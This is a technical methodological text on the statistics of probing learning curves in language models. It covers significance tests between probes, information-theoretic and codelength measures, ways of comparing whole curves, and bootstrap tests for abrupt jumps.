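Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 60 balanced items at two training-set sizes. The probe gets 36 right at n = 316 (p ≈ 0.08) and 40 right at n = 1,000 (p ≈ 0.007). Only the second result is significantly above chance, but this doesn't establish that the representation emerges between 316 and 1,000 examples, because the two scores differ by only four items.

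That conclusion requires a difference between the two probes, and neither p-value tests for one. Suppose both probes get 28 items right, only the larger-n probe gets 12 right, only the smaller-n probe gets 8 right, and both miss 12. McNemar's statistic is (12 − 8)²/(12 + 8) = 0.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.37, and the exact version of the test gives 0.50. The 95% intervals for accuracy, roughly 47% to 71% for the smaller-n probe and 54% to 77% for the larger-n probe, also mostly overlap.

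This doesn't show that the two probes are equally good. In the Gaussian baseline with d = 4,096 and s = 1, accuracy is 0.606 at n = 316 and 0.671 at n = 1,000, so a smooth curve would produce almost exactly 36 and 40 correct answers out of 60. The increase in that case is real, but 60 items are too few to detect it. If the probes agreed and disagreed in the same proportions, the difference would reach significance at about 290 items.

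The number of test items also determines where the first significant result appears. The last column of this table gives the n at which the average accuracy of the same Gaussian baseline reaches the binomial threshold.

| Test items | Correct answers needed | Accuracy needed | Training examples, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75.0% | 3,400 |
| 40 | 26 | 65.0% | 710 |
| 60 | 37 | 61.7% | 400 |
| 100 | 59 | 59.0% | 220 |
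| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% | 19 |

The supposed emergence point moves from 3,400 examples to 19 even though the model, the probe and the true learning curve stay the same. It also varies with the random choice of test items. On a fresh set of 60 items, the accuracy of the probe trained on 316 examples would have been significantly above chance almost half the time. Testing at many training-set sizes further raises the chance of a false positive and requires a correction.

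## Comparing two learning curves

Testing two probes at a single training-set size n can show which does better at that size, but the order may reverse at another. There is also a reason in principle to compare whole curves: with unlimited labels and an unrestricted probe, most representations would do equally well, so they can differ only in how quickly a probe reaches that accuracy as n grows.

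### Why presence cannot rank representations

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* treats probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the average number of bits by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations. It is 1 bit for a balanced two-class label. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations and the true probabilities.

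Suppose BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. The paper calls this a mild assumption, since there are countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. Someone could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the activations contain exactly as much information about any label as the text does. The proof doesn't account for the limited precision of stored numbers. It also doesn't rely on training, so it covers a network with random weights, as long as that network gives different sentences different vectors.

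The paper recommends using the best-performing probe available, however complex. The label entropy H(T) minus a probe's expected log-loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the labels, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For example, if the log-loss on two balanced classes is 0.4 bits per label, the mutual information is at least 0.6 bits. For parts of speech, the estimated mutual information was higher for BERT than for a control based on word identity in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

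On this view, a representation can improve on raw text only by making the label easier to extract, and mutual information does not measure ease of extraction.

### Usable information

One reply is to restrict the probe. Xu and colleagues proposed this in 2020 under the name V-information, where V is a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define it as

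I_V = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where each H_V is the lowest log-loss that any predictor in V can reach, first without the activations and then with them. If a label is the exclusive-or of two features that the activations simply add together, the usable information is zero for linear probes and can be a full bit for quadratic ones.

Usable information is still defined by the best predictor in the family, so it corresponds to the ceiling of a learning curve and doesn't reflect how many examples the probe needed. In the Gaussian baseline with s = 1, activations with 1,024 and 4,096 entries have the same ceiling and therefore the same usable information for linear probes, but their half-way sizes are about 250 and 990 examples.

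Pimentel and Cotterell therefore let the amount of data enter the definition. Their Bayesian mutual information is

I(n) = H(T | n examples) − H(T | R, n examples).

Each H is the expected log-loss, on new data, of a learner that starts with a prior over its parameters and updates on n examples. The first learner uses only labels, and the second also uses activations. The prior is chosen so that I(0) = 0. Under standard conditions, I(n) approaches the usable information as n grows. If the learner's family of predictors includes the true distribution, this limit is the full mutual information.

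This quantity breaks some familiar rules of information theory. It can increase with more data or when the input is processed, and it can be negative. In one of their examples, two variables are independent, but the learner's prior favors a match between them. With two equally likely classes and no data, the learner predicts a match with probability 2/3. Its log-loss is then 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit if it ignores the second variable, so the information is −0.085 bits.

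The same happens with real representations. When data were very scarce, the learner overfitted BERT's high-dimensional vectors and did worse than predicting label frequencies. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, made the most information available.

For balanced classes, I(n) is roughly 1 bit minus the held-out log-loss, so a learning curve plotted in log-loss is close to I(n) turned upside down. The match is not exact because most probes use one fitted weight vector instead of averaging over a posterior.

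### Area and codelength

The area under a learning curve reduces it to one number, which depends on the horizontal axis. With ten sizes that double from 32 to 16,384 and accuracies a₁ to a₁₀, the average height on a logarithmic axis is

(½a₁ + a₂ + … + a₉ + ½a₁₀) / 9.

On a linear axis, the interval between the last two sizes accounts for half of the area. The two axes differ even more over Wu and Wei's range of 32 to a million labels, where sizes above 100,000 make up 90% of the linear axis and 22% of the logarithmic one. The researcher should fix the axis and the range before looking at the curves, because if the curves cross, either choice can determine which one has the larger area.

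Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a number with a more concrete meaning. Alice has activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without compression, at log₂K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those examples, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue up to example n. The total is the online codelength:

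L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁).

Each pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The codelength is approximately the area under the log-loss curve when training-set size is plotted on a linear axis. The compression is the uncompressed length, n log₂K, divided by the codelength.

They tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every distinct word has a fixed random tag. The data contained about 950,000 words, and the probe was a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on ELMo representations.

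| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but the codelength for random tags is 1.7 times that for real tags. With enough data, a probe can memorise nearly all the random tags, but only word by word. Real tags follow a pattern that takes fewer examples to learn, though some depend on context, which word embeddings lack. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had a shorter codelength for the real tags.

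Codelength also separates trained from untrained networks more widely than accuracy does. On parts of speech, a probe on the first layer scored 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. In Voita and Titov's figures, the online codelength for coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) was shorter for word embeddings (60 kilobits) than for random layers (65 kilobits), although they write that random layers beat embeddings on every task with both coding methods.

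Codelength requires nested training sets and depends on the order of the examples, so a researcher should average it over several shuffles. Messages from one conversation should stay in the same block, as they should in the split into training and test sets. With a separate test set, a researcher can estimate codelength without further training by multiplying each block's size by the test loss of the probe that encodes it, then adding the results.

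*An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, by Gjinika, Arici and colleagues, reports compression at successive checkpoints of three small Pythia models. Each value summarizes a learning curve over training-set size n, but the plots show these values against pretraining progress. The datasets have 2,000 or 4,000 sentences and the smallest training set is 0.1% of the data, so the first probe is trained on at most four sentences.

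### A gradual and an abrupt curve with the same codelength

Take 256 balanced binary labels and train probes on the first 32, 64 and 128. Sending the first 32 labels uncompressed costs 32 bits. Suppose the three probes have losses of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 bits per label on the blocks that follow, which contain 32, 64 and 128 labels. The codelength is

32 + 0.9 × 32 + 0.7 × 64 + 0.4 × 128 = 156.8 bits.

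Now suppose that the first two probes learn nothing and the third does very well, with losses of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2:

32 + 1.0 × 32 + 1.0 × 64 + 0.2 × 128 = 153.6 bits.

The second curve stays at chance and then falls abruptly, but the two codelengths differ by only 2%. A flat curve with a loss of about 0.54 bits from the first probe onwards would also give a codelength of 153.6 bits. Codelength measures how easily a probe learns the labels on average over the dataset, with half of the weight on the last block here, so it cannot detect a jump.

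### Surplus description length and sample complexity

If the best possible probe still has some loss, codelength grows without limit as the dataset grows, and the ranking of two representations can change with dataset size. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song et al., 2020) illustrates this with a parity task. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label is whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that equals the label except for occasional random errors.

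If the noisy bit is wrong 10% of the time, it gives 90% accuracy at any n. The raw string is nearly useless until the training set contains d linearly independent strings. Solving a system of equations then reveals the hidden subset. With d = 100, accuracy is about 52% after 95 examples and 99% after 105. The representation is fixed, so this is also a clear case of a real jump from the learning method.

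Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. The sample complexity is the smallest n at which the expected loss L(n) is at or below the target. The surplus description length adds up the loss above the target at every size:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε).

This sum stops growing once the curve falls permanently below ε. If the available data run out before then, a researcher can report the sum as a lower bound.

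One of their experiments compared three representations for recognising handwritten digits: features from a network trained on other images, the raw pixels, and the compressed code of an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input). Losses are in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Measure | Training examples | Image features | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per item | 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
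| Loss per item | 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Codelength | 60 | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Codelength | 31,936 | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.1 | 31,936 | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| Sample complexity, ε = 0.1 | 31,936 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

The autoencoder has the lowest loss with 60 examples and the highest with 31,936. Its codelength at the larger size is still shorter than the pixels' codelength, because codelength includes the losses at smaller sizes, where the autoencoder did better. Surplus description length cannot rank the autoencoder and the pixels, because one of the two values is only a lower bound.

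In a second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo's layers, with either 461 or 474,838 examples. Whitney and colleagues conclude that the best representation changes with dataset size, whether it is judged by loss or by codelength. In this experiment, that is true only of codelength, which is shortest for the embedding layer at the smaller size and for the first layer at the larger one. The first layer has the lowest loss at both sizes.

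The two curves from the 256-label example show how much depends on the target. For these figures, the loss on the uncompressed first block is taken to be 1 bit per label.

| Measure | Gradual curve | Abrupt curve |
|---|---|---|
| Codelength | 156.8 | 153.6 |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.5 bits | 41.6 | 64.0 |
| Sample complexity, ε = 0.8 bits | 64 | 128 |
| Sample complexity, ε = 0.5 bits | 128 | 128 |
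| Sample complexity, ε = 0.3 bits | over 128 | 128 |

A researcher who chooses the loss threshold ε after seeing the curves could make either one look better. Whitney and colleagues recommend basing ε on the requirements of the application or on the loss that a large model reaches on the raw data.

Their method for finding the sample complexity also assumes that loss never rises with more data. This assumption can fail for an unpenalised probe near its interpolation threshold, where loss may fall to the target, rise above it and fall to it again as the training set grows. A search that repeatedly halves the range could find either of the sizes at which loss falls to the target.

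Sample complexity and half-way size can give very different impressions of the gap between two curves, because half-way size is relative to each curve's own ceiling. For the all-layer probe on truth, the half-way sizes of Wu and Wei's smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models differ by a factor of 34. To reach an AUROC of 0.80, the probe needs about 310,000 labels on the smallest model and 480 on the largest, a factor of about 650. On the smallest model, it does not reach 0.85 even with a million labels.

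### Testing the difference between whole curves

In a fair comparison, the researcher trains both set-ups on the same examples in every draw and scores them on the same test items. This works for two layers or two probe types, and also for two models, because the researcher can run the same texts through both. Suppose each set-up's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across draws, and draws that give one set-up a high score tend to do the same for the other, with a correlation of 0.8. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With separate draws for each set-up, it would be 4.2 points, and the researcher would need five times as many draws for the same precision.

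To test whether the two curves differ in area, the researcher can compute the difference for each shuffle of the training pool and average these differences. If the two set-ups are interchangeable, swapping their names within a shuffle changes only the sign of that shuffle's difference. The permutation test therefore flips the signs at random, perhaps 9,999 times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Unlike a label-permutation test, it needs no retraining. With nested training sets, each flip must apply to the whole curve, because neighbouring points share examples.

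The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Three shuffles give eight sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.25, however large the difference. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six shuffles.

The area test can detect a small difference that runs along the whole curve. Suppose one curve leads the other by half a point at each of ten sizes, with 20 draws per size and the standard deviation of 1.9 points from above. At any single size, the lead is only 1.2 standard errors. Averaged over all ten sizes, it is 3.7 standard errors with fresh draws at each size, but about 1.8 with nested draws if the differences at n and 2n have a correlation of 0.71. Nesting makes estimates of the gain between sizes more precise, but it makes averages over sizes less precise.

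The area test can miss curves that cross, because a lead at small n cancels a deficit at large n. It also doesn't show where the curves differ. Ten separate tests at the 5% level would have up to a 40% chance of at least one false positive if their errors were independent.

A maximum-statistic test keeps the chance of even one false claim across the whole curve near 5%. At each size, the researcher divides the mean difference by its standard error to get a t-value. After every round of sign flips, the researcher recomputes all ten t-values and records the largest in absolute value. The 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold at every size. With 20 draws, it will usually lie between 2.09, the ordinary threshold for one test, and about 3.17, the threshold after dividing the 5% level by ten. It is closer to 2.09 when the results at different sizes are strongly correlated. The researcher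 reports a difference at any size where the absolute value of the observed t-value exceeds the threshold.

Both tests treat the test items as fixed, so they don't account for error from the choice of test conversations. A researcher can check this error by calculating how much each conversation contributes to the difference in area under the two curves, then randomly flipping the sign of each conversation's contribution. A bootstrap that resamples training draws and conversations together, as for a single training-set size, accounts for both sources of error.

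### Intervals for the ceiling and the half-way size

The same bootstrap can provide intervals for the numbers that describe a curve. In each repeat, the researcher resamples whole shuffles and test conversations, using the same selection for both set-ups, and refits a Hill curve to each. The researcher records the difference between the ceilings and the ratio of the half-way sizes. The interval for each runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile over 2,000 repeats. Computing the ratio inside each repeat keeps the benefit of pairing, which is lost when comparing two separate intervals.

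The estimates of the ceiling and the half-way size depend on each other. If a curve hasn't levelled off, one repeat may fit a high ceiling with a large half-way size and the next a low ceiling with a small one. A scatter plot of the two estimates across repeats shows this. In that case, sample complexity at a fixed target is safer to report, because it only requires interpolating between measured points. If more than 2.5% of the repeats never reach the target, the 95% interval has no upper end.

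These intervals don't account for a badly chosen formula or for the choice of models. For truth in Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei resampled the three seeds and got a 90% interval of 3,053 to 3,879 for B, the constant that sets the half-way size for a whole family of models. When they refitted B on every set of two to seven consecutive model sizes, the 21 results ranged from 2,171 to 5,055, so the choice of models affected B more than which training examples the seeds drew. All 21 values are still far above the 404 they found for Qwen3.5, so the difference between the two families does not depend on which models the fit included.

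### Reporting curves that cross

When two learning curves cross, naming a single winner is misleading. A useful report gives the training-set sizes at which each set-up is significantly better by the maximum-statistic test, the difference in accuracy at both ends of the range, and an interval for the crossing point. To get the interval, the researcher finds the size at which the difference changes sign in each bootstrap repeat. Some repeats will have no crossing and others several, and the report should give the number of each. Near the crossing there is normally a range of sizes where neither set-up is significantly better, but this does not establish that they are equal there.

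Which of two models needs fewer labels can depend on the target AUROC, as two of Wu and Wei's models show. With the all-layer probe on truth, Qwen2.5-14B reaches an AUROC of 0.80 after 2,100 labels and 0.85 after 3,700, while the 32B model needs 4,700 and 6,800. To reach 0.90, the 14B model needs 17,000 labels and the 32B model needs 9,900. The interpolated curves therefore cross between 6,800 and 9,900 labels.

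They also used laws fitted on the models up to 14B to predict that the all-layer and last-token probes on the 32B model would cross at 9,300 labels. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. The prediction is close, but the measured crossing was interpolated between 3,162 and 10,000 labels, with three seeds at each size. That gap is too wide to locate the true crossing to within a few hundred labels.

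### What to resample

The 32B prediction was one case of a broader test. Wu and Wei took every model with at least three smaller relatives, on all six datasets, and randomly drew 200 combinations of model and number of labels. For each combination, they used the laws to choose between the two probes. The chosen probe was the better one, or within 0.005 of it, in 82% of the draws. The figure was 68% for a fixed rule of using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above.

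The laws and the fixed rule led to different errors in 92 draws, and the error was lower with the laws in 60 of them. A sign test, which compares this split with fair coin tosses, gives p = 0.005.

That p-value assumes 92 independent results. Only six models qualify, so there are 36 pairs of model and dataset, each with a learning curve of about ten training-set sizes. If the laws predict the crossing correctly on one curve, they will tend to do better at several neighbouring sizes. The experimenters also chose to score only 200 combinations. If they had scored all of the roughly 360 and found the same proportions, the p-value would have fallen to about 0.0001 without any new probes.

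At the other extreme, each curve would count as only one result. The same 65% success rate would then mean 23 or 24 wins out of 36, with a p-value of 0.13 or 0.07 respectively. The true strength of the evidence probably lies between these extremes, and resampling whole curves would show where.

Wu and Wei handled this better in a different comparison. They predicted the next larger model's error at the largest number of labels, first with the size law and then by assuming it would equal the error of the largest model already measured. The law's prediction was within 25% of the measured error in 52 of 72 cases, compared with 35 for the simple assumption, a difference of 24 percentage points. Many of these predictions use overlapping data. On Qwen2.5, for example, the fits to three, four, five and six models share most of their data.

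They therefore resampled 36 settings, each a combination of probe, task and model family, and kept all the predictions in a setting together. This gave a 95% interval of 8 to 39 points for the gap, and p = 0.008. In a harder test, which involved predicting results for models several sizes larger, the gap was larger, at 45 points, but with only 11 settings the interval was 9 to 77.

The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to.

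| The claim should hold for | Unit to resample | Units in Wu and Wei's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| New training examples of the same kind | Training draw | 3 at each size |
| New test requests | Pair of requests | 1,800 for prompt injection |
| New tasks | Dataset | 6 |
| New model families | Family | 5, or 3 in the prediction tests |

The prompt-injection test set has 36,000 rows, made from 1,800 pairs of requests, with each request placed in ten different documents or messages. If the probe treated all ten versions of a request alike, an error bar calculated as if the rows were independent would be too short by a factor of about 3.2.

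Resampling the 36 settings still treats two tasks on the same Qwen models as independent. If the unit is the model family, there are only three units, so the two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.25 even if one law did better in every family.

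## Testing for a jump

A test for a jump has to compare a learning curve with what a smooth curve could have produced. The null hypothesis should be that accuracy is a smooth, saturating function of the training-set size n, such as a Hill curve, plus random error. Most standard tests for a break use a flat or straight line as the null hypothesis instead. Comparing two learning curves with each other can't show whether either one contains a jump.

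### Why a straight line is the wrong null hypothesis

Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a rising accuracy curve has to bend eventually, whether training-set size is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. With precise enough measurements, a test will therefore reject the hypothesis of a single straight line for almost any probe that learns something.

The Gaussian baseline with d = 4,096 and s = 1 is a good example. Take its exact accuracies, with no random error, at ten sizes from 32 to a million. The best straight line in x = log n predicts an accuracy of 0.90 at a million examples, where the true value is 0.84. Segmented regression fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

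accuracy = a + b·x + c·max(0, x − τ),

where c is the change in slope. The best fit puts the breakpoint at about 21,000 examples and removes 90% of the straight line's squared error. The ordinary F-statistic for the change in slope is about 66, with a p-value below 0.0001, yet the curve has no break. The breakpoint doesn't mark the rise either. It is about 21 times the half-way size of 990, where the curve is already levelling off.

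With enough draws, a smoothly rising curve produces a significant rise between neighbouring training-set sizes, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, a t-test between each neighbouring pair also risks false positives, which is why Yan and colleagues considered it but did not make it their main method. *A Test for Jumps in Metric-Space Conditional Means* (2025) reports simulations in which a test that compared average outcomes on either side of a cut-off found far too many jumps in curves that were smooth there.

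Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, applied segmented regression to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to label next. They tracked several quantities as the number of labels grew, which is much like increasing n. They fitted connected straight lines to each quantity and chose the number of breakpoints by BIC, a criterion that balances fit against the number of fitted constants. Some of their experiments trained linear classifiers on frozen image embeddings, which is close to probing.

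One of those quantities is simply proportional to 1/√n, which has no break anywhere. At ten equally spaced sizes from 1,000 to 10,000, adding a breakpoint at 3,000 still cuts the straight line's squared error on this curve by a factor of 13, and BIC favours the break by 21 points. (A difference of 10 usually counts as very strong evidence.)

Machnio and colleagues' definition of a transition also requires slope changes in at least two quantities and a change in which quantity is largest. But they first standardise every quantity to the same mean, so unless the curves are identical, the largest quantity must change somewhere along the axis.

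The choice of null hypothesis is harder to check when a series is very short. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports emergence-like jumps in most of nine measures of behaviour because a power law poorly fitted the results from three model sizes. It notes that fitting a power law with a break needs at least five points. These data can't distinguish a smooth bend from a jump, since both can pass through any three points.

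A 2026 study screened 65 tasks in each of eight open-weight model families for abrupt gains in performance as models scale. It used segmented regression more cautiously, only as a diagnostic, and defined jumps with an empirical detector. That seems sensible, because the follow-up on 27 of the tasks had 37 checkpoints across the eight families, or fewer than five per family on average, and a line with one breakpoint already has four constants to fit. The study's horizontal axis is the model checkpoint, not the probe's sample size, so the jumps it found occur between networks with different weights.

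### Correcting for the search

An ordinary F-test assumes that the researcher chose the breakpoint before seeing the data. If the researcher tries every possible breakpoint and keeps the best, the largest F-statistic will often look significant by chance. Piepho and Ogutu (2003) explain in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression* that standard likelihood theory fails here because the breakpoint doesn't exist under the null hypothesis.

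The sup-F test compares the largest F-statistic over all candidate breaks with a higher threshold than a test at a known break would use. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives thresholds for long series. When one parameter may change, the 5% threshold is 3.79 for a break at a known point and 8.68 for a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. At a known point, a statistic of 8.68 would have a p-value of about 0.003, so ignoring the search makes a borderline result look very strong.

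This mistake can also occur in software. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes a tool that searches for the breaks with the smallest squared error, takes a p-value from the ordinary F distribution, and reports one minus that p-value as its confidence. For a single shift in the mean of a long series, the tool would report 99.7% confidence for a statistic of 8.68, although one in twenty series with no break would produce a larger statistic.

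Davies' test makes the correction differently. According to R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, it runs an ordinary test at several possible breakpoints, ten by default, takes the smallest p-value and adjusts it for the search. The adjusted p-value is an upper bound, so the test is slightly conservative. The software uses the small-sample version only for an ordinary linear model, so fitting the same data as a generalized linear model gives a p-value that is too small. The test doesn't estimate where the break is.

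R Documentation recommends a related test, the pseudo-score test, because it is more powerful. *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies* (2024) proposes this test partly because researchers can calculate its power without simulation and use the result to plan a sample size.

With ten sizes, these corrections solve only part of the problem. Even with 15% left out at each end, a segment can have only two points, which a line fits exactly. The sup-F thresholds also assume that the predictor and the errors behave the same way throughout the series, but log n rises along a learning curve. Most importantly, both tests still have a straight line as their null hypothesis. In the Gaussian example, the p-value stays below 0.001 even after multiplying it by ten to allow for Davies' ten breakpoints.

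A transformation can give these tests a better null. Let f be the share of the distance from chance to the ceiling that the probe has covered. On a Hill curve,

ln( f / (1 − f) ) = g(ln n − ln h),

which is a straight line in ln n. A researcher who knows the ceiling can transform the scores and apply Davies' test to them. Near the ceiling, however, the transformation magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in f shifts the result by 0.04 when f is 0.5 and by about 0.5 when f is 0.98. A wrong ceiling also bends the line, so the method works best on sizes well below the ceiling, with the ceiling estimated from separate data.

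### Adding a step to a smooth curve

Another approach is to fit a Hill curve with and without a step, which adds a constant to every score above some size. BIC can then compare the two fits. With normal errors,

BIC = N ln(RSS/N) + k ln N,

where N is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of fitted constants. Lower is better.

A step has two parameters, its height and its location, so the usual formula adds a penalty of 2 ln N. Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort (2014), in *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models*, show that the penalty should be 3 ln N. The error in the estimated height shrinks as 1/√N, but the error in the estimated location shrinks as 1/N, so the location counts as two parameters. They derived this result for curves that are flat between jumps. With ten training-set sizes, a step must reduce the squared error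 by 37% to offset the usual penalty and by 50% to offset the corrected one.

Even the stricter rule gives many false positives at N = 10. A Hill curve with a known chance level has three constants, which leaves seven degrees of freedom. If the step's location is chosen in advance, adding the step has about a 5% chance of halving the squared error through random error alone, but the step could go in any of the nine gaps between the ten sizes.

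Entering all 200 probes from 20 draws as separate points doesn't fix this, because the Hill curve is only an approximation and each of its errors would then count 20 times as evidence for a step. Grønneberg and colleagues warn that counting real discontinuities is a different task from approximating a smooth curve with steps.

The researcher can also leave out one size, fit both curves to the other nine, predict the missing score, and repeat this for every size. If the step only fits noise, the stepped curve should predict worse than the plain Hill curve. But with ten sizes, this check can easily miss a real jump. Suppose accuracy jumps by 10 points between the fifth and sixth sizes. When the fifth is left out, the researcher can't tell from the remaining data whether the jump comes before or after it, so the stepped curve's prediction for that size may be off by the full 10 points.

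### Simulating the largest step

A parametric bootstrap is better suited to a short learning curve, such as one with 20 training draws at each of ten sizes, because it uses a smooth curve as the null hypothesis and includes the search for a jump.

1. Average the scores at each size and fit a Hill curve to the averages.
2. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, subtract the fitted rise from the observed rise. Divide this excess by its standard error, and record the largest result.
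3. Create simulated scores by adding random errors to the fitted curve. The errors should have the same spread at each size, and the same correlation between sizes, as the real differences between draws.
4. Analyse the simulated scores exactly like the real ones. Average them, refit the Hill curve and record the largest standardised excess.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 another 1,998 times, then compute the p-value as in a label-permutation test, with the simulated curves in place of the shuffled runs.

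For the errors in step 3, the researcher can adapt the wild bootstrap that *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) describes for economic time series. This method multiplies each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 or −1, and adds the result to the fit without a break. For a learning curve, the residuals can be each score's difference from the average at its training-set size, enlarged by about 3% for 20 draws because these differences slightly understate the true spread.

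If each size uses a fresh draw, each difference gets its own random sign. If the draws are nested, all ten differences from one shuffle must get the same sign, to preserve the correlation between sizes. For a plain average, the errors at n and 3.16n have a correlation of about 0.56. Treating these errors as independent would overstate the standard error of a step by about 50% and could make the test miss a real jump.

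Pooling unequal variances can cause both false positives and missed steps. Suppose the standard deviation between draws is 3 points at the five smallest sizes and 0.5 points at the five largest, and the researcher uses one pooled value. A one-sided 5% test of a step between two small sizes would give a false positive about 12% of the time, while a real step between two large sizes would be very hard to detect. Using a separate standard error for each step avoids both problems.

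O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the standard sup-F thresholds performed poorly when variances differed, while a wild bootstrap did well. Boldea and Hall recommend bootstrapped thresholds even when the conditions for the standard ones hold. But *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018) proves validity for long series, so a researcher with ten training-set sizes should check the false-positive rate by running the whole procedure on simulated smooth curves.

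That check matters because the Hill curve may be the wrong smooth curve. When it is fitted to the exact Gaussian baseline at the ten sizes, it is off by up to 0.8 points and understates the rise from 1,000 to 3,162 examples by 0.6 points. Accuracy in this baseline varies by only about 0.4 points between draws, so with 20 draws the standard error of that rise is about 0.13 points, and the bootstrap would show a highly significant jump even though the baseline has none. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with other smooth curves, including the Gaussian formula with s and the effective dimension left free, and report the largest p-value. It also helps to set a minimum excess in advance, such as 3 points, below which a significant result doesn't count as a jump.

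The simulated errors come from differences between training draws, so they leave out the error from the choice of test items. Repeating the analysis on a second test set would show whether this matters. The jump test can also miss jumps that occur at a different n in each draw, so the researcher still needs to plot the individual scores.

### Extra sizes or extra seeds

If the standard deviation between draws is 3 points, a step measured with 20 fresh draws at each size has a standard error of 0.95 points. An excess then has to reach about 2.4 points to be significant, after allowing for a search over nine gaps. With three draws at each size, it has to reach about 6.2 points, even if the researcher knows the standard deviation exactly.

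More draws reduce the noise, but they can't show what happens between two measured sizes. On Wu and Wei's 32B model, AUROC rises by about 0.15 between 3,162 and 10,000 labels, which is only about 0.01 above the limit for a Hill curve with g = 1.

Adding four sizes inside the gap, at about 3,980, 5,010, 6,310 and 7,940 labels, would divide it into five equal steps on a logarithmic axis. The same kind of Hill curve can rise by at most 0.029 in each step. If the whole rise of 0.15 happened in one step, the excess would be about 0.12, twelve times the excess across the whole gap. Getting the same ratio of excess to noise by adding seeds at the two original sizes would take well over a hundred times as many seeds. If the rise were spread evenly, accuracy would increase by 0.03 in each step, and the curve would be steep there without a sudden break.

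Extra seeds at 32 labels or at a million would help even less, because they improve the estimates of the starting level and the ceiling but add no measurements where the two explanations differ. Automated methods can also choose where to measure next. *Sequential Adaptive Design for Jump Regression Estimation* (2019) develops a strategy for doing this on curves and surfaces with jumps. When the first results influence where to measure next, the final test needs new data.

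### Confirming the jump

The first learning curve should serve only to propose a jump. *Tractable Algorithms for Changepoint Detection in Player Performance Metrics* (2025) follows this rule for sports data, using a scan to suggest where a change occurred and a separate part of the data to test it. Wu and Wei did something similar with their scaling laws, recording their prediction for each larger model before measuring that model.

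Before collecting new results, the researcher should write down the score, the smooth curves to use as null hypotheses, the range of n where the jump should occur, the sizes to test within that range, and the number of draws. For example, the researcher might predict that AUROC will rise at least 0.03 above every fitted smooth curve between 3,000 and 10,000 labels. Switching from AUROC to accuracy or widening the range after seeing the new results would make the study exploratory again.

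The first repetition uses the same probe and dataset with new training draws, preferably from examples that the first curve did not use. If the jump disappears, the original was probably a chance result that stood out because it was the largest of several steps. For the same reason, a real jump will often be smaller the second time, and the researcher should plan for a smaller one. With a true excess of 2 points and the earlier standard error of 0.95 points, a search over nine gaps would detect the jump only about 33% of the time. Testing a single gap named in advance raises this to 68%, and also doubling the draws to 40 raises it to 91%. A failed repetition with low power is only weak evidence that the jump was not real.

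The next step is to repeat the test on a second dataset for the same property, with different entities, sources and wording. If the jump recurs in new draws from the first dataset but not in the second dataset, the likely cause is something specific to the first, such as repeated entities, a surface cue, or a rare subgroup that entered the training set late. The half-way size can differ between datasets, so the plan should allow a wider range of n here and correct for searching that range. A jump that recurs at a very different n would still count against any claim that the model needs a particular number of examples.

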